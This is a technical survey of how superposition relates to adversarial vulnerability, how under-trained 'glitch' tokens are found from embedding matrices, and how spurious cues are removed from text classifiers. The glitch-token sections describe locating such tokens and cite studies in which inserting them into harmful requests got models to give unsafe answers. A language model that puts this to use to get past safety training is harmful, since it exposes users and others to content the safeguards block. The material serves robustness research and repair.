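Column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction that represents feature $i$. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b$ is a learned list of offsets, or biases. Each feature is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, so features are rarely active when $S$ is high.

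Elhage and colleagues trained the model on five features of unequal importance, with two dimensions to store them in. When all features were always active, the model kept the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. At $S = 0.8$ it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At $S = 0.9$ it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Overlap is useful for rare features because they seldom occur together and so seldom interfere with each other. The ReLU removes any interference that pushes an inactive feature below zero, and a slightly negative bias removes small positive interference. Without the ReLU, the model never stores more features than it has dimensions.

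### Attacking one feature through the others

The directions in a regular pentagon lie 72 degrees apart. If each has length 1, the overlap between two of them is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.309 for neighbours and −0.809 for the others. Before the bias and the ReLU, the model therefore reads the first feature as

$$r_1 = x_1 + 0.309\,(x_2 + x_5) - 0.809\,(x_3 + x_4).$$

If only $x_3$ is active, with a value of 1, the reading is −0.809, and the ReLU turns this into the right answer, zero. But an attacker can change all five values slightly at once. Suppose the changes $\delta_i$ have a total length of $e$, meaning that $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2} = e$. The most effective changes are proportional to the coefficients in $r_1$, and they shift the reading by

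$$e\sqrt{1 + 2(0.309)^2 + 2(0.809)^2} \approx 1.58\,e.$$

If the five features each had their own dimension and were orthogonal (at right angles to one another), the reading would be $x_1$, and the largest possible shift would be $e$. If the attacker leaves $x_1$ unchanged, the pentagon still allows a shift of $1.22\,e$, while the orthogonal arrangement allows none. The whole shift is an error, because the first feature has not changed.

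The figure 1.58 is the square root of 2.5, the number of features per dimension. In general, if $n$ directions of length 1 spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, an attacker can shift a reading by up to $e\sqrt{n/m}$. With 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, two features typically overlap by only about 0.1, but an attacker can still shift the target feature's reading by $3e$ without changing that feature. This assumes that the attacker controls every feature separately. A real attacker changes pixels or words, which may not allow every combination of feature changes.

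Elhage and colleagues attacked their trained models in the same way. For each feature they computed the most effective perturbation, with a length of 10% of the average input's, and then used whichever one did the most damage. As they made features rarer, vulnerability rose more than threefold compared with a model without superposition. It closely tracked the number of features per dimension, which they measured as

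$$\frac{\|W\|_F^2}{m} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \|W_i\|^2.$$

The sum is roughly the number of stored features, because a stored feature has a length of about 1 and an ignored feature has a length of about 0.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the experiment with 100 features and 20 dimensions and found a correlation of about 0.99 between features per dimension and vulnerability. Making features rarer also changes the inputs, which could confuse the comparison, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the effect rather than create it, because fewer active features leave an attacker fewer outputs to influence. With a more standard attack, vulnerability dipped when the features formed opposite pairs, so the arrangement of features matters as well as their number.

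### Patterns in the data as a rival explanation

Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice, partly because there are good explanations that don't involve it. The best known is in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), which uses "features" to mean patterns in the input rather than directions in the activations. It argues that images contain patterns that people don't notice but that do predict the label, and that a small perturbation can overwrite them. A model that recognises cats by a faint texture will usually be right, but an attacker can fool it by adding that texture to a picture of a dog.

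Their main evidence is an experiment in which they perturbed images until a model mistook them for another class, gave each image that wrong label, and trained a new model on the result. The new model did well on ordinary images with correct labels, which would be surprising if the perturbations were meaningless noise. Gorton and Lewis reply that superposition could also explain this. A perturbation that raises the "cat" reading through overlap activates a mixture of features that are themselves useful, and a new model could learn from those. They don't support this argument with an experiment.

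Adversarial examples also often fool several independently trained models, but both theories predict this. Models trained on the same data may rely on the same faint patterns or arrange their features in similar ways.

Two interventions could distinguish between the theories. One reduces the overlap without changing the data or the features the model stores. If the model becomes harder to fool, overlap was at least partly responsible, because the patterns in the data still predict the label as well as before. The other removes the faint patterns from the data without changing the overlap. If the model stays equally vulnerable, those patterns were not the cause. Gorton and Lewis could not try the first intervention on a real model because they had no way to control superposition in one.

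### Predicting attacks from the arrangement of classes

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues came close to the first intervention by forcing networks through a narrow layer. They began with an artificial task in which each input number is evidence for one of several classes, and the right answer is the class with the largest total. This task has no faint patterns for a model to pick up. Because they could also recompute the right answer after each perturbation, they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the model's answer but not the right answer.

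The network compresses the input to $h = W_e x$ and gives each class $c$ the score $w_c \cdot h$. To raise class $k$ over class $j$ as efficiently as possible, an attacker should use

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j).$$

The attacker thus changes each input number according to how well its direction lines up with the difference between the two class vectors. When class vectors overlap, the attacker also changes input numbers that are evidence for classes unrelated to $j$ or $k$.

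Stevinson and colleagues compared this formula with perturbations from projected gradient descent, a standard attack that takes many small steps in whichever direction most increases the model's error. The cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30. A close match is expected, because the network is linear and its gradient follows nearly the same formula. None of 1,000 attacks succeeded when there were as many dimensions as classes, which is a more informative result.

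They also tested whether attacks transfer between networks trained on the same task. When the inputs were independent, each training run arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the inputs forced nearly the same arrangement every time, 98% transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues next trained 12-layer vision transformers on four image collections, with a narrow layer inserted just before the output. They used only the output weights to predict how an attack from one class to another would affect the scores of the remaining classes, then correlated these predictions with the effects of successful attacks. For instance, one attack that changed the model's classification from truck to car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, were as follows.

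| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Accuracy on ordinary images | Average overlap between classes | Correlation of predicted and actual effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.12 | 0.16 |

The correlations describe the form of successful attacks and don't measure how often attacks succeed. The high value for two dimensions is also partly a result of the design, because with ten classes in a plane, any move towards one class changes the scores of the others in a nearly fixed way. The bottom row may be the most informative, because attacks still succeeded there when the classes hardly overlapped, and the overlap predicted little about them. Either these attacks have another cause, or they use overlap in earlier layers, which this test does not measure. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition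 is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

A model can develop such overlap even without a narrow layer. Strengthening weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions that the activations effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Someone looking for weaknesses could therefore use the output weights to predict which classes an attack is likely to disturb, but this should work well only when the classes are crowded into few dimensions.

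### Does separating the features help?

If overlap makes models fragile, a model whose neurons each respond to a single concept should be more robust. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared these "monosemantic" features with ordinary ones. They trained ResNet-18, a convolutional image network rather than a transformer, without labels. To get monosemantic features, they either changed the training so that features could not be negative or applied an SAE to the trained network. They then trained a simple classifier on each set of features, with some labels deliberately wrong.

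With correct labels, classifiers using ordinary, SAE and non-negative features all scored between 66 and 67% on a 100-class set of photographs. With 90% of the labels wrong, the classifier using ordinary features fell to 34.4%, compared with 45.9% for SAE features and 48.1% for non-negative features. Both kinds of separated features also did better than ordinary ones on images with added noise.

But resisting wrong labels is different from resisting an attacker, since sparse features may help a classifier cope with bad labels simply by making them harder to memorise. Zhang and colleagues found a sign of this when they fine-tuned the network on small training sets. The non-negative version scored lower on the training images and higher on new ones. The SAE also leaves the underlying network unchanged, so any overlap there remains. In their one experiment on a transformer, Zhang and colleagues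 fine-tuned the chat model Llama-2-7b with a method meant to keep the changes to its features separate. They report preliminary evidence that the model improved at its new tasks while keeping more of its safety training. None of these experiments involved adversarial attacks.

### What adversarial training does to the features

Researchers have also made models robust to see whether superposition falls. The usual method is adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs to the training data. In a brief test by Elhage and colleagues, it reduced superposition in toy models, but eliminating superposition took perturbations 80% as large as the input. Gorton and Lewis saw the same reduction with much smaller attacks. Their robust models were often harder to fool than the remaining superposition would suggest.

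Gorton and Lewis's evidence from real networks is indirect. They trained SAEs on ordinary and robust versions of ResNet-18, and the SAEs reconstructed the robust version's activations more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as evidence that the robust version has less superposition. In the last stage of the network, attacked images activated an average of 351 SAE features, compared with 126 for clean images, which is consistent with attacks working by activating many overlapping features.

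It could also reflect a weakness of the SAE, which learned from clean images and may describe unusual activations poorly. SAE readings can shift even when the input changes only slightly. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found this with paraphrased text in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. A change in the reported features therefore does not by itself show that the model's own representation has broken.

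*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) suggests a way to combine the two theories. Adversarial training may teach a model to drop fragile patterns, which leaves it with fewer features to store and so less overlap. In Elimadi's toy model with 30 strong features and 70 faint ones, adversarial training removed exactly the 70 faint features at all four levels of sparsity, while ordinary training kept all 100 features at the two highest levels.

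However, the experiment's design makes this outcome likely. "Fragile" here just means faint, and the attacks were at least roughly five times as large as the highest value a faint feature could take. A faint feature also contributes about 900 times less to the squared error than a strong one, so dropping it adds little to the model's error. A fragile pattern in a real image might matter far more for getting the right answer.

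*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) reports a larger experiment. Elimadi continued training GPT-2 small on a billion tokens, once normally and six times with adversarial attacks of varying strength on the token embeddings. An attack raised the loss by 0.36 in the most robust version that passed the checks and by 1.64 in the normally trained one. Both versions still chose the right name in over 99% of sentences of the Mary-and-John type.

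An SAE reconstructed the robust model's activations with 2.65% less error than the normal model's. On the name task, 1,196 SAE features were active at the relevant tokens in the robust model, compared with 1,612 in the normal model. To reproduce 95% of the behaviour, the robust model needed 2,000 connections between components and the normal model needed 16,000. But at 85% both needed 1,000, and at 70% the robust model needed about twice as many as the normal one. In a second pair of models, trained on different text, the robust model also needed fewer connections at 90% and 95%. Robust training may therefore make a circuit easier to find only when researchers want a nearly complete account of the behaviour.

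Elimadi's study is the most careful of the adversarial-training studies and the only one on a language model, but it does not measure overlap directly. Besides the SAE results, Elimadi reports that robust training concentrated the variation in the activations along fewer directions, and treats this as a sign of simplicity. But in the vision transformers that Stevinson and colleagues studied, fewer effective dimensions were associated with more interference. Concentrated activations may also be easier for an SAE to reconstruct, whether or not the features overlap less. The experiment also cannot show that overlap caused the original vulnerability, because it changed robustness and observed the internals, rather than changing overlap and measuring robustness.

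As the model became more robust, its score on a task that requires giving a later year than the one provided fell from 0.67 to 0.44, on a scale from −1 to 1. Elhage and colleagues had predicted that robust models would perform worse because they have to give up some features, though extra training on distorted inputs could hurt performance for other reasons. The altered embeddings also don't correspond to anything a user could type, so the gain in robustness may not carry over to unusual or misleading text.

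## Tokens a model never learned: finding them in the embedding matrix

Elimadi's attacks on GPT-2 small used embeddings that match no real token. Some real tokens also cause failures, because they appeared so rarely in training that the model never learned to interpret their embeddings. These are called under-trained tokens, or glitch tokens when they visibly disrupt the output. A user can trigger the failure by typing the right string, and researchers can find many such strings from the model's weights alone.

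### Why a vocabulary contains unused tokens

A tokenizer learns its vocabulary before the language model is trained, often from different text. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a set size. A string that is common in the tokenizer's training text but absent from the model's gets a token that the model is never trained on.

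A single file can be enough to put tokens in a vocabulary. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traced several tokens of the code model StarCoder2 to one document that demonstrates very long variable names in Java. BPE also keeps the intermediate pieces of longer tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary contains " TheNitromeFan", which looks like a username, and " TheNitrome", which rarely occurs without "Fan".

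A training step gives the model information about the input embedding $e_i$ of token $i$ only if the token occurs in the text. Otherwise $e_i$ keeps its random starting value, which is usually small, or weight decay shrinks it further:

$$e_i \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\, e_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. If each step removes 0.001% of the vector, 500,000 steps leave less than 1% of it.

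The output vector $u_i$, which determines the token's logit, changes at every step. In the simplest form of training,

$$u_i \leftarrow u_i - \eta\,(p_i - y_i)\,h,$$

where $h$ is the final vector of the residual stream, $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to token $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if that token was the right one and 0 otherwise. For a token that never occurs, $y_i$ is always 0, so every step pushes $u_i$ away from $h$. All unused tokens receive similar pushes, and their output vectors end up pointing in a similar direction.

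### How the tokens came to light

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found these tokens by accident while developing a way to search embedding space for prompts that produce a chosen output. To see whether related tokens lie close together, they clustered the token embeddings of GPT models and looked up the token nearest to each cluster's centre. The same few strings kept appearing, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint", though they rarely belonged to the cluster whose centre they were nearest to.

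Rumbelow and Watkins found that many of these tokens had embeddings among the closest to the average of all 50,257, but they had no good explanation for this. Their first guess, that these were the tokens with the shortest embeddings, was wrong.

When asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT answered "distribute". A version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions responded to such requests with "I can't hear you", spelled out unrelated words or insulted the user. It also sometimes gave different answers to the same prompt at temperature 0, a setting that should always produce the same answer.

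They then asked this model to repeat every token in the vocabulary, and tested the few thousand suspect tokens on ChatGPT. Of the 374 that remained, they classed about 241 as "merely confused". These were mostly pieces of familiar words, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics". The other 133 or so were truly strange. Many looked like text from web shops, game logs or Reddit threads. Such text may have been in the tokenizer's data but not in the model's more carefully selected data.

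### From a matrix to a ranked list

Land and Bartolo turned this into a method that starts from the weights. They first set aside tokens that contain incomplete characters and tokens that no text can produce. They found the second group by converting each token to text and back and checking whether the same token came out.

They then ranked the remaining tokens by one of two indicators. If a model has separate input and output matrices, the indicator is the length of the input embedding, $\|e_i\|$, and the shortest embeddings are the most suspicious. Some models use one matrix for both purposes, so the pushes on the output vectors also move the input embeddings, and length is less informative. For these models, Land and Bartolo took a set $R$ of tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders, averaged their output vectors, and measured how far each token's direction is from that average:

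$$u_{\text{ref}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} u_i, \qquad C_i = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_{\text{ref}}}{\|u_i\|\,\|u_{\text{ref}}\|}.$$

A score near zero is suspicious. In a made-up two-dimensional example where $u_{\text{ref}}$ is $(3, 4)$, a token at $(2, 3)$ scores about 0.002 and a token at $(4, -3)$ scores 1.

" SolidGoldMagikarp" is entry 43,453 in the vocabulary of GPT-J, an open model that reuses GPT-2's tokenizer. Rumbelow and Watkins found that its embedding was 0.0628 from the average embedding, the fifth smallest distance in the vocabulary after they removed some dummy entries. The fragment "GoldMagikarp" had the eighteenth smallest. Because GPT-J has separate input and output embedding matrices, Land and Bartolo used the length of the input embedding instead. Their measure also placed " SolidGoldMagikarp" among the 2% most suspicious tokens, which they then tested with prompts.

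### Testing the candidates

Land and Bartolo tested tokens with three prompts that repeat a token many times, which should make a model likely to produce it again. They counted a token as confirmed under-trained if its probability stayed below 1% on all three. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was confirmed in GPT-J and in Microsoft's Phi-2, but not in GPT-2. The same token can therefore be under-trained in one model and usable in another.

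They could check the ranking itself on OLMo v1.7 because its developers provided counts of how often each token occurs in the training data. The indicators correlated closely with these counts for both common and rare tokens. Prompting with all 49,575 testable tokens confirmed 191 as under-trained. Testing only the top 2% of the ranking would have found 175 of these, or 92%.

The results for other models varied widely (the last column is calculated from their counts).

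| Model | Vocabulary | Tested | Confirmed | Confirmed share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 | 0.02% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 | 0.06% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 | 1.62% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 | 1.23% |
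| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 | 0.31% |

GPT-NeoX has very few confirmed under-trained tokens, probably because its tokenizer and the model were trained on the same dataset. In Qwen1.5, 83% of the tested tokens failed, so the 2% cut-off probably missed many more. The two Gemma models have the same vocabulary size but very different numbers of confirmed tokens. The larger model may be better at copying under-trained tokens. If so, the test measures the model's copying ability as well as how well the token was trained.

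The acronym and bracket studies began with a task and examples of it, whereas this method uses only the weights to produce a ranked list of inputs to try. Its main advantage over testing from the outside is speed, since a vocabulary is finite and Rumbelow and Watkins had already tested an entire one by prompting. Developers can also use it after a small trial run, before they pay for the full training.

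The list is also useful for testing closed models. Land and Bartolo took suspicious tokens from open models that share a tokenizer with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many of them. garak, a program that scans language models for vulnerabilities, includes prompts based on the 2023 list. A model with a different tokenizer will probably split those strings into ordinary pieces, so passing this test is little evidence that it has no weak tokens of its own.

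### What the tokens can do

The best-documented harm is that models misread or miscopy text. Land and Bartolo asked models to reformat a list of passwords in Python code without changing the passwords. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 altered some of the strings and sometimes failed to detect the difference afterwards. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that could arise in normal use. When someone mentions "fortawesome", a name associated with an icon library, the model describes a game about building forts, but it identifies the library if the name is written with a space in the middle.

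Glitch tokens may also weaken safety training. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang et al., 2026) reports that models gave unsafe responses 96% of the time on average when attacked with glitch tokens. In *GlitchPatch*, inserting such tokens into harmful requests led to unsafe answers 23% of the time, so the risk depends heavily on the attack and the models.

Rare tokens can also reveal private information about training. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) shows that they help an outsider infer whether a particular dataset was used to train a tokenizer.

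### Current models and what the indicators miss

Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, examined the embeddings of gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI published in 2025. The model's tokenizer extends GPT-4o's, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card. About 936 tokens had very short embeddings, but nearly all of these were reserved entries or stray bytes. Many Chinese tokens from spam and adult websites had unusually long embeddings, as did some tokens in Abkhaz and other languages, so a search for short embeddings would miss them.

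Some of these tokens cause failures. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". Finke also asked several models to translate the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest embeddings. GPT-5 and gpt-oss failed on many of them, but Claude 4 identified all of them correctly, so the strings themselves are not too hard for a language model.

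Finke could not explain why these embeddings are long, and commenters objected that length depends on many things besides how often a token occurs. But the unusual embeddings also pointed in more similar directions than embeddings normally do. An indicator based on direction, like Land and Bartolo's second one, might therefore find them where one based on length does not.

Results from other methods also suggest that fixed patterns in the embeddings miss some tokens. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024), a search based on clusters of embeddings found 63% of glitch tokens on average across eight models. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) instead searches for tokens that make the model's next output uncertain. Within the first 1,000 candidates, it found 612 glitch tokens on average across ten models, about 10% more than earlier methods. This improvement is modest, so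 the simple indicators remain a reasonable place to start.

The most recent survey, by Tang and colleagues, uses a much broader definition. It asked ten open models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. Between 11.9 and 19.5% of tokens failed at least one task. These figures are not comparable with Land and Bartolo's, because a model can be well trained on a token and still miscount its characters. Between 15 and 29% of the failing tokens failed only the counting task. Llama 3.1 8B also had more failing tokens (22,026) than Llama 3.1 70B (15,878), although both use the same vocabulary.

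Evidence about the newest closed models is weaker. *GlitchPatch* cites a case involving Claude Opus 5, but *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026) describes a prompt that refers to text "below" without providing any. The model seems to invent the missing text, which has nothing to do with under-trained tokens. For GPT-6, *GlitchPatch* cites a user's bug report about endless repetition.

### Repairs

Developers can prevent much of the problem by training the tokenizer on text that resembles the model's training data, as Land and Bartolo recommend. Developers can also prune the vocabulary. *From Where Words Come* (2026) removed tokens from code tokenizers, starting with those that appeared most under-trained. The first several thousand removals did not lengthen the encoded text.

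Pruning is riskier after a model is trained, because BPE may need an under-trained token to build a useful one. Tang and colleagues tried deleting the merge rules that produce failing tokens in Llama 3.1 8B. This fixed 37% of those tokens but broke 10% of the normal ones, and the total number of failing tokens rose. In Qwen3.8, for example, removing "rastructure" also prevented the tokenizer from forming "Infrastructure". *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) avoids such damage by removing only tokens that aren't needed to build longer ones, but this leaves fragments like "rastructure" in place.

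Filtering the inputs is another option, but a filter that rejects every suspicious token would also reject legitimate text, such as the Abkhaz word or the name of the icon library.

For each failing token, *GlitchPatch* looks for other ways to divide the same string into tokens that the model handles well. It tests the most promising ones and stores the best in a table. When the failing token appears in a user's text, the program substitutes the stored sequence. Across the ten models, this fixed 85% of failing tokens on average. GlitchEdit, which changes the embeddings, fixed 58%, and the *GlitchProber* (2024) approach, which corrects activations while the model runs, fixed 25%.

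The substitution does not affect text without failing tokens. In broader tests on questions, copying and code completion involving these tokens, accuracy rose from 45 to 68%, which suggests that the substitution helps in practice. It cannot help when there is no other suitable way to split a string, which was true of 5% of the failing tokens in Qwen3.8. The table applies to only one version of a model, so developers have to rebuild it after each round of fine-tuning.

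## Text classifiers that use the wrong cue: gender, word overlap and formatting

A classifier can fail because it relies on a spurious feature, such as gender in text or the background in an image. If all the nurses in the training data are women, a model that sorts people by profession can score well by using the word "she" as a cue, but it will then fail on male nurses. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier with this fault, identified its gender-related features and removed them.

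### Cutting gender out of a classifier

The experiment used Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies that also records each person's gender. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so the labels could stand for either profession or gender. The usual fix is to give more weight to examples where the cue misleads, but the training set had none. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

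The classifier is a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M, a small open language model, and takes as input the average of the residual stream over all tokens. To see what the classifier relied on, the team used SAEs to rewrite the model's activations as sums of features. They kept whatever the SAEs failed to reconstruct as an extra term, so the rewriting does not change the output.

The importance of a feature is the change in the classifier's loss $m$ when the feature is set to zero. Testing every feature separately would take too long, so they estimated the change from gradients at ten points between zero and the feature's actual value $f_i$:

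$$m(f_i = 0) - m \;\approx\; -f_i \cdot \frac{1}{10}\sum_{\alpha} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\right|_{\alpha f_i}, \qquad \alpha = 0,\ 0.1,\ \dots,\ 0.9.$$

A single gradient would be cheaper, but it underestimated the effects in the earliest layers.

This gave a circuit of 67 features. The researchers inspected each one by hand, using the passages of general text on which it was most active and the tokens whose probabilities changed when they ablated it. One feature was active on female-related words in biographies of women and promoted "husband" and "née", so they marked it as irrelevant. They kept another that responded to "RN" and "nurse". They marked 55 features as irrelevant in total and set them to zero. They call the method SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). As an optional last step, they retrained the linear layer on the same biased biographies.

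The table shows accuracy on the balanced test set. The gender column gives the share of outputs that match the person's gender, so 50% is ideal.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Restricted to 20 chosen concepts | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
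| 55 features removed using balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed using balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With four groups of equal size, the first row implies that the original classifier was right about 99% of the time on male professors and female nurses, and about a quarter of the time on female professors and male nurses. After the ablation, retraining on biased data helped because most of the gender signal was gone, which left the linear layer to learn from the remaining features.

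The neuron result is poor even though the researchers used the balanced labels to choose which neurons to remove. They had planned to select neurons by hand, but gave up because they could not tell what the neurons responded to. Raters gave features important to this task an average interpretability score of 81.5 out of 100, compared with 36.0 for neurons. The raters were machine learning researchers, so other people might score them differently.

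Many features in the circuit just detect gendered pronouns or names. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that this makes the task too simple to validate the method. In the post's comparison, a classifier trained on the biased biographies with gender-related tokens deleted reached 92.7% on the unbiased data, while one trained on unbiased biographies reached 89%. The first classifier read only the token embeddings of a different language model, and the approach worked less well with Pythia's embeddings. Its lead was also measured with only one random seed. Even so, deleting a list of words seems to be enough for this task.

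Deleting words requires someone to know that gender is the problem, whereas a person inspecting a circuit might notice a cue that nobody suspected. This advantage is the best reason to prefer SHIFT, but the experiment does not test it, because Marks and colleagues put the gender cue into the data themselves. A better test would hide a cue in the data and compare how often people who haven't been told about it find it with and without the circuit.

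### Removing the cue during fine-tuning

SHIFT repairs a classifier that has already learned the cue. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, try to stop a model from learning it. They look for directions in the activations that represent unwanted concepts, using either an SAE or principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. During fine-tuning they remove these directions from the activations:

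$$h \leftarrow h - VV^\top h,$$

where the columns of $V$ are an orthonormal basis for the unwanted directions. Training then has little reason to strengthen a link between the concept and the answer, since the layers after the ablation cannot read the concept from those directions. Once training is over, the researchers switch the ablation off.

They tested this on multiple-choice tasks in which an unintended cue also predicted the right answer during training. With the ablation, models more often followed the intended rule on new questions where the cue and the rule led to different answers. They also applied the ablation to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. It cut misaligned answers to about a tenth without reducing performance on the training task.

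Switching the ablation off is useful in a general-purpose model, which still needs to represent gender to choose the right pronoun, even if gender should not affect its guess about a person's profession. But as with SHIFT, someone has to recognise the unwanted concept among the candidate directions.

### Finding the cue from outside

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, search for spurious cues using only a classifier's inputs and predictions, so their method is a useful comparison with those that inspect a model's internals. They studied natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI, a large collection of such sentence pairs.

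To start the search, a language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false. A program then checks which patterns are associated with a particular label and repeats the check on held-out examples. This reduced 625 candidates to ten.

A pattern in the data may not affect the classifier, so the next step is to remove it and watch the prediction. GPT-4o rewrites a sentence pair so that the pattern disappears but the right answer stays the same, and a second language model checks the rewrite. For an original pair $x$ and its rewrite $x'$, the effect on the label $y$ that goes with the pattern is

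$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x') - p(y \mid x).$$

The table lists five of the ten patterns. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label with and without the pattern, so a value of 1 means no association.

| Pattern | Label | Share of that label's examples | Odds ratio | Average Δp (points) | Confirmed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | entailment | 88.5% | 3.5 | −15.0 | both models |
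| Negation in the hypothesis | contradiction | 31.6% | 2.9 | −7.9 | both models |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 9.1% | 3.3 | −11.1 | both models |
| Absolute words of opposite meaning | contradiction | 1.6% | 8.1 | −10.1 | BERT only |
| "Always" or "every" in the premise, "never" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 1.0% | 10.0 | −7.4 | neither |

Word overlap has the largest effect even though it predicts the answer poorly. Only 39% of the pairs with more than two words in common are entailments, compared with a third expected by chance. These figures imply that about 69% of the non-entailment pairs also have more than two words in common.

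The 15-point effect is an upper bound, because the rewrite removes all the patterns in a pair together and may also change other properties of the text. In an audit of 100 rewrites, 94 preserved the right answer.

The test in the last row may have had too few examples to detect a real effect, because the pattern is rare. The pattern's average effect was 7.4 points, about as large as that of negation, which Ravuru and Srivastava did confirm. They nevertheless take the row as evidence that a strong association in the data need not influence the model. The evidence that RoBERTa resists some of the cues that affect BERT is stronger, because the effects of those cues on RoBERTa were below 3 points.

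To repair the classifiers, the researchers grouped the training data by the confirmed patterns. The most effective method for natural language inference trains the main model alongside a small one that receives only the patterns, so that learning them does less to reduce the main model's training error. On HANS, a test set designed to detect reliance on word overlap and similar shortcuts, this raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0%, though the result varied considerably between training runs. RoBERTa's accuracy rose 4 points from 74.5%.

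They also applied the method to a classifier of toxic comments. Six of the ten patterns it found contained words for demographic groups, such as "Muslim" or "black". Retraining the last layer of BERT on balanced groups raised accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. Earlier work had reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups.

UNMASK found these cues without reading any activations, so inspecting a model's internals is not necessary to find spurious features that someone can describe as a simple rule about the text. UNMASK would miss a cue, such as topic or style, that no such rule captures.

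UNMASK's repair would also fail on the biographies that Marks and colleagues used. UNMASK checks whether a classifier still predicts the label associated with a cue when the cue is present but that label is wrong, and it balances the training data with such examples. The biased biographies contain no male nurses or female professors, so UNMASK would have no such examples to use. SHIFT can still work without them because the researcher judges from a feature's meaning whether the classifier should use it.

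### Would an ordinary probe do as well?

Formatting can also mislead a classifier. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) found that a classifier of harmful prompts had learned to associate academic formatting with harmlessness. They also reported that classifiers trained on SAE features did slightly better than ordinary ones.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested that advantage on 113 datasets, mainly with the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they chose whichever of five ordinary probing methods did best on validation data, then chose again with SAE probes included. They chose an SAE probe for 14 datasets, but average performance on the test data fell slightly. SAE probes gave no overall benefit when training data were scarce or one class was rare.

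They did not help with wrong labels either, although Zhang and colleagues had found that SAE features make an image classifier more resistant to such labels. The two studies differ in model, task and feature selection method, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

Kantamneni and colleagues also suggest why the earlier comparison favoured SAEs. It used one dataset and summarised each text by the highest value of each feature over all tokens. This summary suits SAE features, which are active on particular concepts, but not raw activations, whose individual entries usually have no meaning. In Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, SAE probes that used this summary beat ordinary probes that used only the last token on 19.6% of datasets. This fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could learn which tokens to attend to.

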